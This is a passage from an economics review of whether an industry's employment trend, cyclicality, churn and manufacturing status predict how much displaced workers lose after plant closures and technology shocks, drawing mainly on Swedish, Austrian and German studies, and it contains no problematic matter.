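# Industry Employment Trend, Cyclicality and Churn as Predictors of Who Gains and Loses Work After a Technology Shock

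## What the four industry measures are and why they might predict

A technology shock is a datable change in technique that alters how much labour a given output needs. Examples include the power loom, the automatic telephone exchange and, more recently, industrial robots and generative AI. Such changes put some people out of work, and people who lose very similar jobs often fare differently afterwards. Two machine operators of the same age and schooling might lose their jobs in the same year to the same kind of equipment, one in an industry that had added jobs for a decade and the other in an industry that had shed them. Why might the history of each industry affect how these workers fare?

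A worker's industry might matter because how much losing a job hurts depends on what other work the worker can get and how much better the old job was. Industries differ in both respects, and official statistics record many of the differences before any shock arrives. Four measures look like promising predictors: whether the industry was growing or shrinking, how its employment moves with the business cycle, how much hiring, leaving and reshuffling of jobs it normally has, and whether it belongs to manufacturing or services. Researchers use overlapping terms for several of these and mean different things by "the effect on jobs", so the definitions need care.

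### Headcount, incumbents and entrants

A technology shock can change an industry's net employment, the lives of its incumbents (workers already there when the shock arrives) and the openings for entrants (those who would have joined later). One of these outcomes can improve while another worsens.

A new machine might do the work of 100 people in an industry with 1,000 jobs. If 100 workers retire or quit over two years and employers do not replace them, employment falls by a tenth without any layoffs. The 100 people who would otherwise have been hired miss out on those jobs, and most of them will never know it.

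If employers in an industry of 1,000 workers dismiss 100 operators and hire 100 technicians to run the machines, industry employment stays flat, even though 100 incumbents have lost their jobs and entrants with the right training have gained work. If the machines also lower the product's price, and demand responds strongly enough, sales rise so much that the industry employs more people overall, but some of the original operators may still be out of work.

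An incumbent worker's prospects also depend on jobs outside the industry. A displaced worker (one who loses a job because the establishment closes or cuts staff) may leave a collapsing industry and do well in another. So a measure could predict how displaced workers fare without predicting the industry's headcount, or the reverse.

### Trend, churn and excess reallocation

Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, followed Swedish workers whose workplaces closed, and their formulas make a convenient standard. The employment trend compares an industry's employment at the end of roughly ten years with its employment at the start:

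trend = (end − start) / average of start and end

An industry that goes from 200 jobs to 160 has a trend of −40/180, or −0.22, where 180 is the average of the two job counts. Dividing by the average treats gains and losses symmetrically. A climb from 160 back to 200 gives +0.22, whereas the ordinary percentage change would be −20 percent on the way down and +25 percent on the way up. Dividing by the average also keeps the measure between −2, for an industry that vanishes, and +2, for one that did not exist at the start, so a tiny industry that grows very fast over a decade cannot outweigh the rest.

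The trend does not show why an industry's employment changed. Employment may have fallen because of imports, changing tastes or an earlier wave of the same technology. In that last case, the trend already partly measures the shock, so its success as a predictor would be less impressive than it looks.

Churn concerns the people who pass through jobs. It counts the hires and separations (quits, layoffs, retirements and other exits) beyond those needed to change an establishment's headcount:

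churn = (hires + separations − absolute change in employment) / average employment

Two invented plants show the arithmetic.

| | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Hires | Separations | Movements beyond the net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 100 | 110 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 0.38 |
| Plant B | 100 | 95 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Both plants | 200 | 205 | 45 | 40 | 70 | 0.35 |

Plant A could have grown by ten with ten hires and no separations. It had 50 movements, 40 more than it needed, and dividing 40 by its average workforce of 105 gives 0.38. Plant B could have shrunk by five with five separations and no hires. It had 35 movements, 30 more than it needed, and dividing 30 by its average workforce of 97.5 gives 0.31.

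Excess reallocation applies the same idea to jobs. Davis and Haltiwanger (1998), in *Measuring Gross Worker and Job Flows*, set out the standard ingredients: job creation is the sum of employment gains at establishments that open or expand, and job destruction is the sum of losses at those that contract or close. Excess reallocation is what remains after subtracting the industry's own net change:

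excess reallocation = (jobs created + jobs destroyed − absolute change in industry employment) / average industry employment

If the two plants make up the whole industry, it created ten jobs, destroyed five and grew by five. Excess reallocation is the 15 jobs created or destroyed minus the net growth of five. That is ten jobs, or about 0.05 of the industry's average employment of 202.5. If both plants had grown, excess reallocation would have been zero, however many people came and went at each. Churn and excess reallocation don't overlap, so of the 85 hires and separations in the example, 70 are churn, ten are excess reallocation and five are the industry's net growth.

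The distinction matters because a technology can raise churn directly by reorganising work inside establishments. If a plant dismisses ten machinists and hires ten programmers, its headcount stays the same, so it adds nothing to job creation or destruction, but churn rises by twenty movements. A researcher who wants a predictor should therefore use churn from before the shock. In the Swedish study, Athey and colleagues instead averaged each industry's churn and reallocation rates over all their years, which treats both as fixed traits.

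Evidence from Maryland makes that treatment more defensible, at least for churn. *Job Flows, Worker Flows and Churning* (Burgess, Lane and Stevens, 1996) uses the state's quarterly wage reports from 1985 to 1993, which cover about 1.5 million employees at a time. Its figures exclude jobs that lasted less than a full quarter and establishments that averaged fewer than 20 employees. Even without these short jobs, churn came to 11 percent of employment per quarter in manufacturing and 19 percent outside it. It made up 46 percent of all hires and separations in manufacturing and 71 percent elsewhere.

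Burgess and his co-authors then sorted establishments into fifths by their churn in the first quarter of the data, relative to their industry's average, and followed each fifth over time. The establishments that began with the most churn still had the most at the end. Sorting whole industries the same way gave almost the same result. When they sorted establishments by employment growth instead, the ranking soon disappeared. Churn thus seems to have the stability that a predictor needs. High turnover looks like a lasting way of running a business, perhaps because training is cheap or because managers prefer to hire quickly and decide later whom to keep.

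Burgess and colleagues also found less churn at establishments that paid more than their industry's average, although pay explained little of the variation in churn. Low churn may therefore partly reflect jobs that people want to keep, which are also the jobs that hurt most to lose. In most establishments, employment grew more slowly after a spell of high churn. They had no settled explanation. Workers may leave when they see decline coming, or turnover may itself damage the business. Either way, churn could help predict headcount as well as how displaced workers fare.

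Churn rates are hard to compare between studies. Quarterly and annual rates are on different scales, and both depend on which short jobs are counted. Churn also changes over time. *Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance* (Davis and Haltiwanger, 2014) estimates that quarterly hires and separations in the American private sector equalled 33.5 percent of employment in 1999 and 24.1 percent by 2010. It is therefore safer to compare an industry's churn with that of other industries in the same period than with a fixed threshold.

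*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) uses "churn" in an unrelated sense, to mean change in the mix of occupations. It adds up the absolute changes in each occupation's share of total employment between the start and end of a decade. For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of American employment between 2012 and 2022, which contributes 1.7 points, and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which contributes 1.4.

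This index can rise without anyone changing employer, because retirements and new graduates can shift the mix of occupations on their own. Heavy turnover doesn't raise it if the same occupations keep their shares of employment. The 1990s were among the calmest decades since 1880 by the occupational index of Deming and colleagues, but Davis and Haltiwanger found that surplus hires and separations rose over much of the decade. From here on, churn means these surplus hires and separations.

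### Industry cycle and cyclicality

The research uses the business cycle in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the industry cycle, an industry's employment growth in the current year, which changes from year to year. Athey and colleagues compute it with the same formula as the trend, but over one year instead of ten.

Cyclicality is a lasting property: how strongly the industry's employment responds when total employment rises or falls. The simplest way to estimate it is to regress industry growth on total growth over many periods,

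industry growth = a + b × total employment growth + error

and to read off the slope b. Consider an industry with a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of zero. When total employment grows by 2 percent, the expected growth of the industry is 3 percent; when total employment falls by 2 percent, the industry should lose 3 percent. Its cyclicality is 1.5 in both years, but its industry cycle is about +0.03 in the first and −0.03 in the second.

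In *Job cyclicality provides timely signals on Texas, U.S. business cycle*, Kalkunte and Yousuf describe a fuller version of this regression used by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It adds past values of both growth rates and reports the long-run response, so the score captures an industry's full response even if it comes a few months late. Using monthly data from 1990 to 2024, the economists class sectors scoring above 1.2 as highly cyclical and those below 0.8 as having low cyclicality. A negative score means a sector's employment tends to rise when total employment falls. Employment swings widely in construction and information, and less in government, health care and finance.

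For its employment projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1997) used the correlation between an industry's employment and gross domestic product instead of a slope. The slope seems better for predicting who loses work, because it measures how much an industry's employment changes when output changes, while the correlation measures only how consistently the two move together. For example, an industry that always loses 0.1 percent of its jobs for every 1 percent fall in output has a perfect correlation but hardly any cyclical risk.

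The two cycle measures should also predict different things. A low industry cycle hurts workers who lose their jobs this year, while high cyclicality hurts them only if they lose their jobs in a slump. It may even help them in a boom, when the industry hires faster than others. On its own, cyclicality should therefore predict how much displaced workers' outcomes vary from year to year, more than whether they are good or bad on average. Its effect may also be hard to separate from that of the trend, since a long decline can happen mostly during recessions.

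In the Swedish data, the industry cycle measures growth from the year before a closure to the year of the closure, so the closing workplaces lower it. If a new machine causes many workplaces to close at once, weak growth that year is partly a result of the shock. The ten-year trend mostly avoids this problem because it ends before the closure.

### Why each measure might predict

Athey and colleagues split a worker's earnings into what the worker could expect to earn elsewhere and the worker's share of any extra value the particular job produces. Displacement can then hurt a worker who finds no new job, or who finds one without that extra value.

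The employment trend might predict who gains and loses work mainly because it reflects job openings. A growing industry has vacancies where a displaced worker's experience still counts, while a worker from a shrinking industry may have to start again somewhere that places little value on it. Wages that are slow to fall can make this worse, because pay in a declining industry may still reflect the years when it was doing better, and a new employer has no reason to match it.

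In a slump, laid-off workers struggle to find jobs because many people with the same skills are looking at once and few employers are hiring. Similar workers can also compete for jobs in good times if one closure puts a large share of a town's workers in one trade out of work.

Churn creates vacancies even when an industry is not growing, because people keep leaving jobs that employers want to fill again. It also lets employers cut jobs without layoffs, which is usually called natural attrition. Suppose an establishment with 100 workers wants only 90. If 12 quit in a normal year, it can hire two replacements and lay off nobody. If only three quit, it must lay off seven.

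Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2011), in *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time*, model this logic and then examine American establishment data, which suggest two limits to it. Quits and layoffs both rise as an establishment shrinks, but layoffs account for most of the reduction when it shrinks fast. Quits also fall when the economy is weak, especially at shrinking establishments. Attrition therefore protects incumbents best when a technology spreads slowly in good times, and may protect them very little when one arrives suddenly in a recession.

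Churn can help or hurt entrants. High turnover ordinarily means many chances to get a first job, and some evidence suggests this matters most for people at the edge of the labour market. Davis and Haltiwanger compared American states over time and estimated that a one-point fall in the quarterly rate of hires and separations lowered the employment rate of men who had not finished high school by about 0.77 points, and by 1.43 points for such men under 25. To separate cause from effect, they used factors such as the share of young people in a state's population, assuming that these affect employment only through the pace of reallocation. This is a strong assumption, and the study compares states, not industries.

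Yet employers can close the openings that high churn creates without dismissing anyone. If a technology lets firms in a high-churn industry stop replacing workers who leave, the usual claim that turnover cushions a shock could hold for current workers but not for people trying to enter the industry.

Working in manufacturing may predict large losses because workers there often have more to lose. Many manufacturing industries pay a wage premium, meaning more than people of the same age, schooling and background earn on average elsewhere, and a displaced worker may not find another employer who pays it. Long-serving workers also build skills specific to a machine, a firm or a trade, which earn them less outside it. Services vary widely, but restaurants are the standard contrast because their workers change jobs often and have skills that many other employers can use.

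This last predictor, the label "manufacturing", may simply bundle the other measures together. Manufacturing had less churn than other industries in Maryland, and Davis and Haltiwanger report that jobs moved between its establishments less than in retail trade. Kalkunte and Yousuf count it among the boom-and-bust sectors, and in many rich countries it has shrunk for decades. Comparing manufacturing industries with each other is one way to check. In the Swedish data, declining, low-churn industries were associated with larger losses even within manufacturing.

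### The matched comparison

All of this requires a measure of how much a displaced worker has lost. Researchers estimate a worker-level effect, which is the difference between what happened to the worker and what would have happened had the job survived. They cannot observe the second outcome, so they estimate it from similar people whose workplaces stayed open. Comparing the worker's earnings before and after the job loss would not isolate the effect, because earnings would have changed anyway.

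Athey and colleagues began with workers aged 24 to 60 who had spent at least three years at a workplace that then closed. They matched each one with three workers who met the same conditions at workplaces that survived and who had a similar estimated chance of facing a closure. They estimated that chance from many characteristics of the worker, the establishment, the industry and the place. They put no condition on what the comparison workers did afterwards, so some later quit or lost their jobs, as displaced workers might have done had their workplaces survived.

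Suppose a displaced worker earned 100 in the year before the closure and 75 in the year after. Three comparison workers also started at 100 and afterwards earned 104, 101 and 95, an average of 100, so the effect of displacement is −25. In a declining industry, the comparison workers might instead end up with 96, 93 and 87, an average of 92. If the displaced worker still drops to 75, the effect is only −17, because earnings would have fallen by 8 even without the closure.

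By the same reasoning, high churn can reduce losses in a second way. Where jobs rarely last, the comparison workers' jobs are insecure too, so displaced workers lose less relative to them. A small effect in a high-churn industry can therefore mean that displaced workers recover quickly or that their old jobs were never very safe, and the estimate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

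The Swedish study uses annual earnings, including zeros for people who earned nothing. This is sensible because wages exist only for people who found work again. Those people are probably not typical of everyone who lost a job, so if the study compared their wages with those of the comparison group, the two groups would no longer be well matched.

The method is valid only if the matching accounts for all relevant differences between displaced workers and their matches. If the more able workers saw the closure coming and left early, those who remained would have earned less than their matches even if the plant had stayed open. As one check, Athey and colleagues used a comparison group of workers at plants that would close a few years later, and the estimates barely changed. This makes it harder to attribute the results to unobserved characteristics of plants that close.

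This approach has two further limits when applied to technology shocks. First, a new technique may lower pay across a whole industry, including at the workplaces that survive. The comparison workers then lose pay too, so subtracting their losses understates the damage. Second, the approach leaves out would-be entrants who were never hired, because they have no lost job to study.

Finding larger losses in shrinking industries does not prove that the shrinking caused them, because older or less educated workers may be concentrated in those industries. This may not matter much for prediction, since an industry measure can help predict losses without causing them. But it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to reduce losses by steering workers into growing industries before a new technology arrives.

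## Closed workplaces in Sweden, 1997 to 2014

Athey and colleagues come closest to showing whether an industry's history still helps predict how much a displaced worker loses once we know the worker's age, schooling, job and town. They put the industry's employment trend, cycle, churn, excess reallocation and manufacturing label into one model with dozens of facts about each worker and workplace. They measure the cycle by the industry's growth in the year of the closure and don't include cyclicality, so their results can show whether a bad year matters, but not whether a boom-and-bust industry is a riskier place to work.

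### The closures and the average loss

The study uses a Swedish register of what every establishment paid each employee from 1985 to 2017. Athey and colleagues counted an establishment as closed if it had at least five employees and then disappeared or lost at least 90 percent of them within two years. To exclude apparent closures that were only reorganisations on paper, they dropped cases in which 30 percent or more of the workers moved together to one new establishment or moved elsewhere within the same firm.

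The final sample included about 21,000 closures between 1997 and 2014 and about 180,000 displaced workers, each matched to three workers from a pool of more than four million. Manufacturing accounted for 37 percent of the displaced workers but only 23 percent of the pool before matching.

Measured against their own earlier pay, displaced workers earned 24 percent less than their matches one year after the closure and still earned 8 percent less after ten years. Much of the early loss came from having no job. Employment fell by 15 percentage points, and 13 percent of displaced workers earned nothing in the year after the closure, compared with 3 percent of their matches. The share of people whose earnings rose by more than half hardly changed, so closures seem to have led few workers to much better jobs.

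When Athey and colleagues tested their variables one at a time, more than 30 of them predicted the size of the loss. Older workers, less educated workers, manufacturing workers, people in routine jobs and people in thinly populated areas all lost more. Workers in industries that were growing that year lost less. But these characteristics tend to overlap. A manufacturing worker in a small town, for example, is also more likely to be a long-serving employee with little schooling. Testing variables one at a time therefore cannot show whether industry helps predict the loss once the other characteristics are taken into account.

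### How the forest ranks workers

Athey and colleagues used a generalized random forest to consider all the variables at once. This machine-learning method searches for groups of people whom the same event affects differently. It consists of many decision trees, each of which is easy to follow on its own.

In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Earnings Losses After Job Displacement*, Gulyas and Pytka (2024) applied the same method to mass layoffs in Austria and printed one tree as an illustration. The workers in it lost about €6,400 a year on average. The algorithm tried every variable and every possible cutoff, and the best first split was by how well the old firm paid. Workers from high-paying firms lost almost €8,300 a year, and the others lost less than €4,000. The algorithm kept splitting each group by whichever variable worked best in it, ending with 27 groups.

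The algorithm picks the split with the highest score:

score = (loss in group 1 − loss in group 2)² × share of workers in group 1 × share of workers in group 2

The first Austrian split put 53.5 percent of the observations on one side and 46.5 percent on the other, so the product of the shares was close to its maximum of 0.25. A split that isolated only 2 percent of the observations would need a gap of more than €15,000 to get the same score. The rule therefore favours large differences between large groups over extreme results for a few people.

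A single tree is unstable, because a slightly different sample can change an early split and everything below it. The Swedish forest has 2,000 trees. Each tree is built from a random half of the data, and each split can use only a random selection of the variables. One part of the tree's sample is used to choose the splits and another to estimate the losses in the final groups, so the same few workers with unusual outcomes cannot both create a group and determine its estimated loss. To predict the loss of a 55-year-old machine operator, the forest gives most weight to workers who often fall in the same final group as that operator.

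Before growing the trees, Athey and colleagues predicted each worker's later earnings and chance of displacement from the same variables, and subtracted those predictions. Without this step, the forest's estimates of the closure's effect might include the slow earnings growth that older workers would have had anyway.

To keep the forest from memorising the outcomes, they also set aside a fifth of the closing establishments for a final test and divided the rest into five parts, or folds, keeping everyone from one closure in the same fold. They trained the forest on four folds, predicted losses in the fifth, and repeated this until every worker had a prediction. No prediction draws on what happened to that worker or to anyone from the same closure.

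Finally, they ranked the workers by predicted loss, split the ranking into tenths, and measured the actual earnings gap between displaced workers and their matches in each tenth. They measured the gap because the forest put workers in the right order but understated how much their losses differed. In the first year, the tenth with the largest predicted losses lost 46 percent of their earnings, and the tenth with the smallest lost 5.9 percent. Over seven years, the first group lost the equivalent of almost two years' pay, and the second a little over four months' pay. The forest also ranked workers successfully in closures from 2015 and 2016, which were not in its training data.

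These are averages for large groups, and individuals within them can fare very differently. *Adjusters and Casualties*, which studies the full distribution of displaced workers' losses, finds that a few suffered catastrophic losses while most recovered quickly. Workers' observable characteristics explained only a small fraction of this variation. Even workers of the same age, gender and education who lost jobs at the same firm had quite different losses. An industry measure can therefore improve an estimate of a group's odds without identifying which of its members will be badly hurt.

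### Swapping industries while workers stay the same

To separate industry conditions from the mix of workers in each industry, Athey and colleagues moved workers between industries inside the model. They took all the displaced workers and kept their personal traits, jobs and towns as they were. They then replaced the figures for each worker's industry with those of another industry in the same year, asked the forest for a new prediction, and averaged the results:

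predicted loss for industry *s* = average over all workers of the forest's prediction (industry figures of *s*, worker's own town, worker's own traits and job)

They did this for every industry and ranked the industries by the average. Every average covers the same workers, so the averages can differ only because of the industry figures.

The swap changes the trend, cycle, churn, reallocation, industry wage premium and sector labels together, so it can show how much they matter as a group but not how much each one matters.

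In the worst quarter of industries, displaced workers lost 32 percent of their earnings in the first year, compared with 17 percent in the best quarter. These are observed losses, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the workers each industry and place employs. Athey and colleagues therefore also ranked the workers by vulnerability, keeping each person's traits fixed and placing that person in every industry and place in turn. The most vulnerable quarter of workers averaged 52 years old and about ten years of schooling, while the least vulnerable quarter averaged 36 and about thirteen.

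| Displaced workers | Loss in worst quarter of industries | Loss in best quarter of industries | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 17% | 15 |
| Most vulnerable quarter | 45% | 27% | 18 |
| Middle group | 28% | 18% | 10 |
| Least vulnerable quarter | 13% | 9% | 4 |

For the least vulnerable workers, the 4-point gap is about as large as its standard error, so the industry may have made no difference to them, but it made a very large difference to the most vulnerable. The gaps within the three groups average roughly 10 points, which suggests that about a third of the overall 15-point gap comes from differences in the mix of workers and the rest from the industries or other factors associated with them.

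Workers also lost more in worse local labour markets, with losses of 30 percent in the worst quarter and 17 percent in the best. The most vulnerable workers lost 49 percent when both their industry and their local labour market were in the worst quarter, and 23 percent when both were in the best. So an industry measure seems most useful for predicting the losses of people who were already likely to do badly.

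### Trend and churn inside and outside manufacturing

The worst and best industries differed on every industry measure.

| Industry measure | Worst quarter of industries | Best quarter of industries | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment trend | −0.156 | 0.268 | 0.084 |
| Industry cycle | −0.035 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Churn | 0.176 | 0.253 | 0.023 |
| Excess reallocation | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.008 |
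| Industry wage premium | 0.063 | −0.022 | 0.039 |
| Share in manufacturing | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A trend of −0.156 means that an industry lost about 14 percent of its jobs over roughly ten years, while 0.268 means that it grew by about 31 percent. The worst industries paid roughly 6 percent more than comparable workers earn in general, and the best paid about 2 percent less. Of the differences in the table, the one in wage premium is the smallest relative to its standard error, and the one in current growth is the largest.

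Every industry in the worst quarter of the table belongs to manufacturing, and none in the best quarter does. Anything that distinguishes Swedish factories from Swedish services will therefore look like a predictor here, whether or not it is connected with the losses. The table's apparent support for all the measures may only reflect this difference.

A better test compares industries separately within manufacturing and outside it. Athey and colleagues include this comparison in an appendix, and it's probably the study's most informative result for choosing among the measures.

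| Industry measure | Manufacturing, worst quarter | Manufacturing, best quarter | Other industries, worst quarter | Other industries, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment trend | −0.284 | 0.062 | −0.048 | 0.348 |
| Industry cycle | −0.043 | −0.006 | −0.007 | 0.021 |
| Churn | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| Excess reallocation | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.131 | 0.163 |
| Industry wage premium | 0.084 | 0.035 | 0.051 | −0.010 |

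The employment trend passes both in manufacturing and outside it. The worst manufacturing industries had lost about a quarter of their jobs over the decade, while the best had grown by about 6 percent. Outside manufacturing, the worst had shrunk by about 5 percent and the best had grown by about 42 percent.

Churn predicted losses only outside manufacturing. Among manufacturing industries, it was practically identical in the worst and best groups. Athey and colleagues write that all the typical attributes of manufacturing, including low churn, also go with larger losses within manufacturing. Their figures support this for the trend, the cycle and the wage premium, and perhaps weakly for reallocation, but not for churn.

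Churn stops predicting outcomes within manufacturing, perhaps because manufacturing industries all have similar turnover, or because differences in turnover matter little to someone whose plant has closed. The averages in the table are compatible with both explanations. Among industries outside manufacturing, the apparent effect of churn may reflect staff shortages. Education, health and public administration, where employers are usually short of staff, make up 23 percent of the best group and only 3 percent of the worst.

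Austrian evidence suggests another reason for caution about churn. Gulyas and Pytka found smaller losses among workers from firms with historically high turnover, but the difference was mainly in wages rather than in days of work lost. They attribute the smaller losses to the comparison workers, whose own jobs at high-turnover firms were less secure.

The employment trend is not a complete predictor. The worst service industries had been shrinking, but none ranked in the worst quarter of all industries. Something else about manufacturing must add to the predicted loss, possibly low churn, high pay or the manufacturing label itself. The comparison within sectors also has no standard errors, and it describes the industries, not how much their workers lost.

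### Where displaced workers go

Many workers who lost jobs in declining industries moved to a different industry. Among people working again three years later, displacement had raised the chance of being in a different broad industry by 33 percentage points in the worst quarter of industries and by 20 points in the best. For the most vulnerable workers, the increases were 42 and 25 points. These comparisons leave out people who never found work, so they are less reliable than the results for earnings.

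When Athey and colleagues included people without work, they found that displacement increased switching by about 20 percentage points at every level of vulnerability. Resilient workers more often returned to their old industry, while vulnerable workers more often dropped out of work. Even in the worst local labour markets, displacement raised the chance of moving to another one by less than 2 percentage points.

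So workers do leave bad industries, but moving doesn't make up for the loss. Evidence from Germany helps explain why. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025), in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change*, followed about 133,000 workers who lost manufacturing jobs and 95,000 who lost service jobs in mass layoffs between 1990 and 2004. They looked separately at low-wage workers, defined as the lowest-paid third after adjusting for pay differences between employers.

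Four years after a manufacturing layoff, 37 percent of the low-wage workers who were employed had left manufacturing, most of them for services such as retail, hospitality and logistics. Those who moved into these services earned 14.9 percent less than they would have without the layoff. The loss was 4.7 percent for those who stayed in manufacturing and 7.7 percent for those who moved into services such as software and finance. Workers who found another manufacturing job may have had advantages that the data do not record, but the differences in earnings losses are large. A high rate of industry switching can mean that workers are adapting or that they had few other options.

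### Choosing whom to help by industry

Athey and colleagues used the closures they had set aside to test several rules for identifying the workers who would lose most if their jobs disappeared. A government could use such a rule to decide whom to offer retraining. One rule was based only on whether a person worked in manufacturing. For each rule, they selected a share of the workers and measured how much those workers lost.

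| Rule for selecting workers | Average loss when selecting 5% | Average loss when selecting 25% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22% | 22% |
| Manufacturing workers at random | 33% | 33% |
| Oldest workers | 43% | 33% |
| Oldest manufacturing workers | 46% | 36% |
| Full forest | 50% | 40% |

Selecting workers by the manufacturing label works surprisingly well for a large programme. When a quarter of workers can take part, it achieves about three fifths of the full forest's improvement over random selection, and does as well as selecting by age. It does much worse for a small programme, because a 60-year-old production worker and a 30-year-old engineer at the same plant get the same label. Adding age makes up a good part of this shortfall.

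Athey and colleagues then used an algorithm to choose the best two variables from the full list, and it chose age and routine work, not any industry measure. For a programme with room for about a tenth of workers, the best rule selects everyone over 59 and people aged 51 to 58 in very routine jobs.

These results may understate the predictive value of the industry measures, because the measure of routine work contains some industry information. The register lacks occupations for about half the workers, and Athey and colleagues gave those workers the average routine-work score for people with the same education in the same industry. They also suggest that routine work may be a proxy for falling demand in manufacturing. The safer conclusion is that industry history is useful in addition to age and the job itself, but is a poor substitute for either.

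### Lost wage premia as a rival explanation

A competing account says that how much a displaced worker loses depends more on the former employer's pay than on the industry's prospects. Some firms pay all their workers more than those workers would earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a firm wage premium and estimate it mainly from how pay changes when people move between firms. On this account, displaced workers lose earnings mainly because they lose that premium.

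Gulyas and Pytka make the strongest case for this account. They followed about 59,000 Austrian workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 1989 and 2009, and included 19 variables in their forest. The firm wage premium was by far the most important variable for losses of earnings and wages. With every other variable held at its median, a worker from the lowest-paying tenth of firms lost about €1,200 a year, and one from the highest-paying tenth lost almost €8,500.

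Manufacturing workers in Austria also lost more than service workers in a simple comparison. Once Gulyas and Pytka held the other variables fixed, the difference disappeared. They concluded that manufacturing workers lose more because factories tend to pay well. Unemployment in the worker's old industry hardly mattered either.

Workers who lost jobs in a recession lost about €570 a year more than those who lost them at other times. In the forest's estimates, 93 percent of this gap came from differences in who lost their jobs and what jobs they had held, and only about €40 came from the recession itself. This result is about national recessions, so it does not directly test cyclicality, which is how strongly a particular industry responds to the national economy. But it suggests that larger losses in a downturn are not necessarily caused by the downturn.

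Helm and colleagues found something similar in Germany. In the year after a layoff, low-wage workers from manufacturing lost 6.1 percent of their pay through lower employer premia, compared with 1.4 percent for those from services. This gap accounts for most of the difference in wage losses between the two sectors.

Athey and colleagues reply that premia cannot fully explain the losses, because losses differ so much among people who lose the same employer. When they ranked coworkers within each closure, the most vulnerable tenth lost 40 percent of their earnings and the least vulnerable tenth lost 12 percent. This gap is hard to explain by a loss that everyone at the firm shares. It counts less against a looser version of the theory, in which some workers get a larger share of the firm's extra pay than others.

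They also found that the losses predicted for workers in other closures in the same industry and town were about as informative as those predicted for a worker's own colleagues. Much of what looks like a feature of the employer may therefore be a feature of the wider market. But employers in the same market can all pay well, so this result does not rule out pay premiums either.

As a further check, Athey and colleagues split workers by the standard estimate of the firm premium and found no difference in losses within each tenth of the forest's ranking. This check alone proves little because, as they acknowledge, the forest's ranking already used the pay levels of the workplace and the industry.

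The type of loss seems to deserve more weight in settling the dispute. In Sweden, workers in the middle of the ranking often moved from well-paid jobs to badly paid ones, as the premium account predicts. The worst-hit workers mostly stopped working, whether their old jobs had paid well or badly. Gulyas and Pytka suggest that Austria and Sweden may look so different because long-run losses come mainly from lower wages in Austria and from lost employment in Sweden. Their own results fit this suggestion, since age, not the firm premium, was the main predictor of lost employment in Austria too.

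Differences in who was sampled probably widen the contrast. The Austrian sample stops at age 50 and leaves out years in which a person has neither a job nor a registered spell of unemployment. The Swedish sample runs to age 60 and includes people with no earnings, counting their earnings as zero. It therefore captures more people who stop working, which increases the measured role of whatever keeps people out of work.

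The Austrian forest could not use the employment trend, because none of its 19 variables measures whether the industry had been growing or shrinking. The closest is average unemployment in the industry over the whole study period, measured for 21 very broad industries. The Austrian results are evidence against the manufacturing label as a cause of larger losses, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the trend.

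The two accounts may also describe different parts of the same process. Workers can lose a premium when they are laid off, and the state of the industry affects whether they can find another employer who pays one. Helm and colleagues' results over time are consistent with this. Three years after a manufacturing layoff, low-wage workers had lost less than 5 percent of their wages if they were laid off in the late 1980s, and nearly 15 percent if they were laid off in the mid-2000s. Lost premia explain more than two thirds of the increase, and changes in who was laid off explain little of it. As manufacturing jobs became scarcer, more of these workers ended up in low-paying services.

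Whether someone works in manufacturing is therefore a useful predictor as long as the sector pays unusually well and keeps shrinking. It could fail in a country or period where either condition doesn't hold.

### From closures to new technology

A workplace can close because its owner retires, its customers leave or its rivals are better, and Athey and colleagues do not separate closures by cause. If a plant closes for reasons specific to it, other employers in the industry still want people with the same skills. But after a technology shock, those employers may also be buying a new machine that makes the skills less useful. Resilient Swedish workers recovered by returning to their old industry, which could be much harder in that case. An industry's long record of growth would also be less reassuring, because the technology may end it.

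Everyone in the sample had spent at least three years at the workplace, which is less typical in a high-churn industry than in a factory. The study does not count partial layoffs as closures, though employers commonly cut jobs this way after buying new equipment. It follows people, so it cannot show whether an industry later gained or lost workers.

Athey and colleagues also warn against reading the differences between groups as causal. If their matching worked, closures caused the 32 percent loss in the worst industries and the 17 percent loss in the best, but the industries did not necessarily cause the 15-point gap. Swapping the industry figures does not solve this problem, because the forest's predictions are based on the people who actually worked in each industry. If shrinking industries had already lost their most employable workers, and the register does not show it, the predictions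 would count the remaining workers' lower employability as an effect of the industry. Moving a worker from a shrinking industry to a growing one might therefore reduce the loss by much less than 15 points.

There is better evidence that technology affects workers through their industry, but it concerns wages, not job loss. Carlsson, Messina and Skans (2016), in *Wage Adjustment and Productivity Shocks*, studied how Swedish wages respond when firms make more or fewer goods from the same inputs. Wages responded three times as much to productivity changes that a firm shared with others in its sector as to changes at that firm alone.

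This result depended on measuring productivity in physical terms, because a firm's revenue per worker can rise with its prices even if its technique doesn't change. In a 2011 draft, Carlsson and colleagues describe how they avoided this problem by using unusually reliable data on Swedish manufacturers' prices and quantities.

The likely reason for the difference is competition for workers. A firm that improves its methods alone has little need to raise pay, because its employees' prospects elsewhere stay the same, but when the whole industry improves, other employers can offer them more. According to Athey and colleagues, the difference came entirely from workers whose education leads mostly to jobs within a single industry. People who can easily work in other industries depend less on what happens to their own, which fits the small industry gap among the least vulnerable displaced workers.

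A technology that spreads through a whole industry should thus affect workers more than the same technology at a single firm, especially if their skills tie them to that industry. Whether workers gain or lose is harder to predict, because better methods can raise the pay of those who keep their jobs while reducing the number of jobs, and a study of wages covers only the people who stayed.

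## Cotton, steel and cars over the long run

In Sweden, an industry's ten-year trend helped predict how much workers lost when their workplaces closed. The history of three American industries gives reason to doubt that the trend also predicts an industry's headcount after a technology shock. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) assembles a century or more of data on each of cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles. Output per hour kept rising in all three, while employment grew for decades and then fell. The past trend was therefore still upward shortly before each industry began to shed workers.

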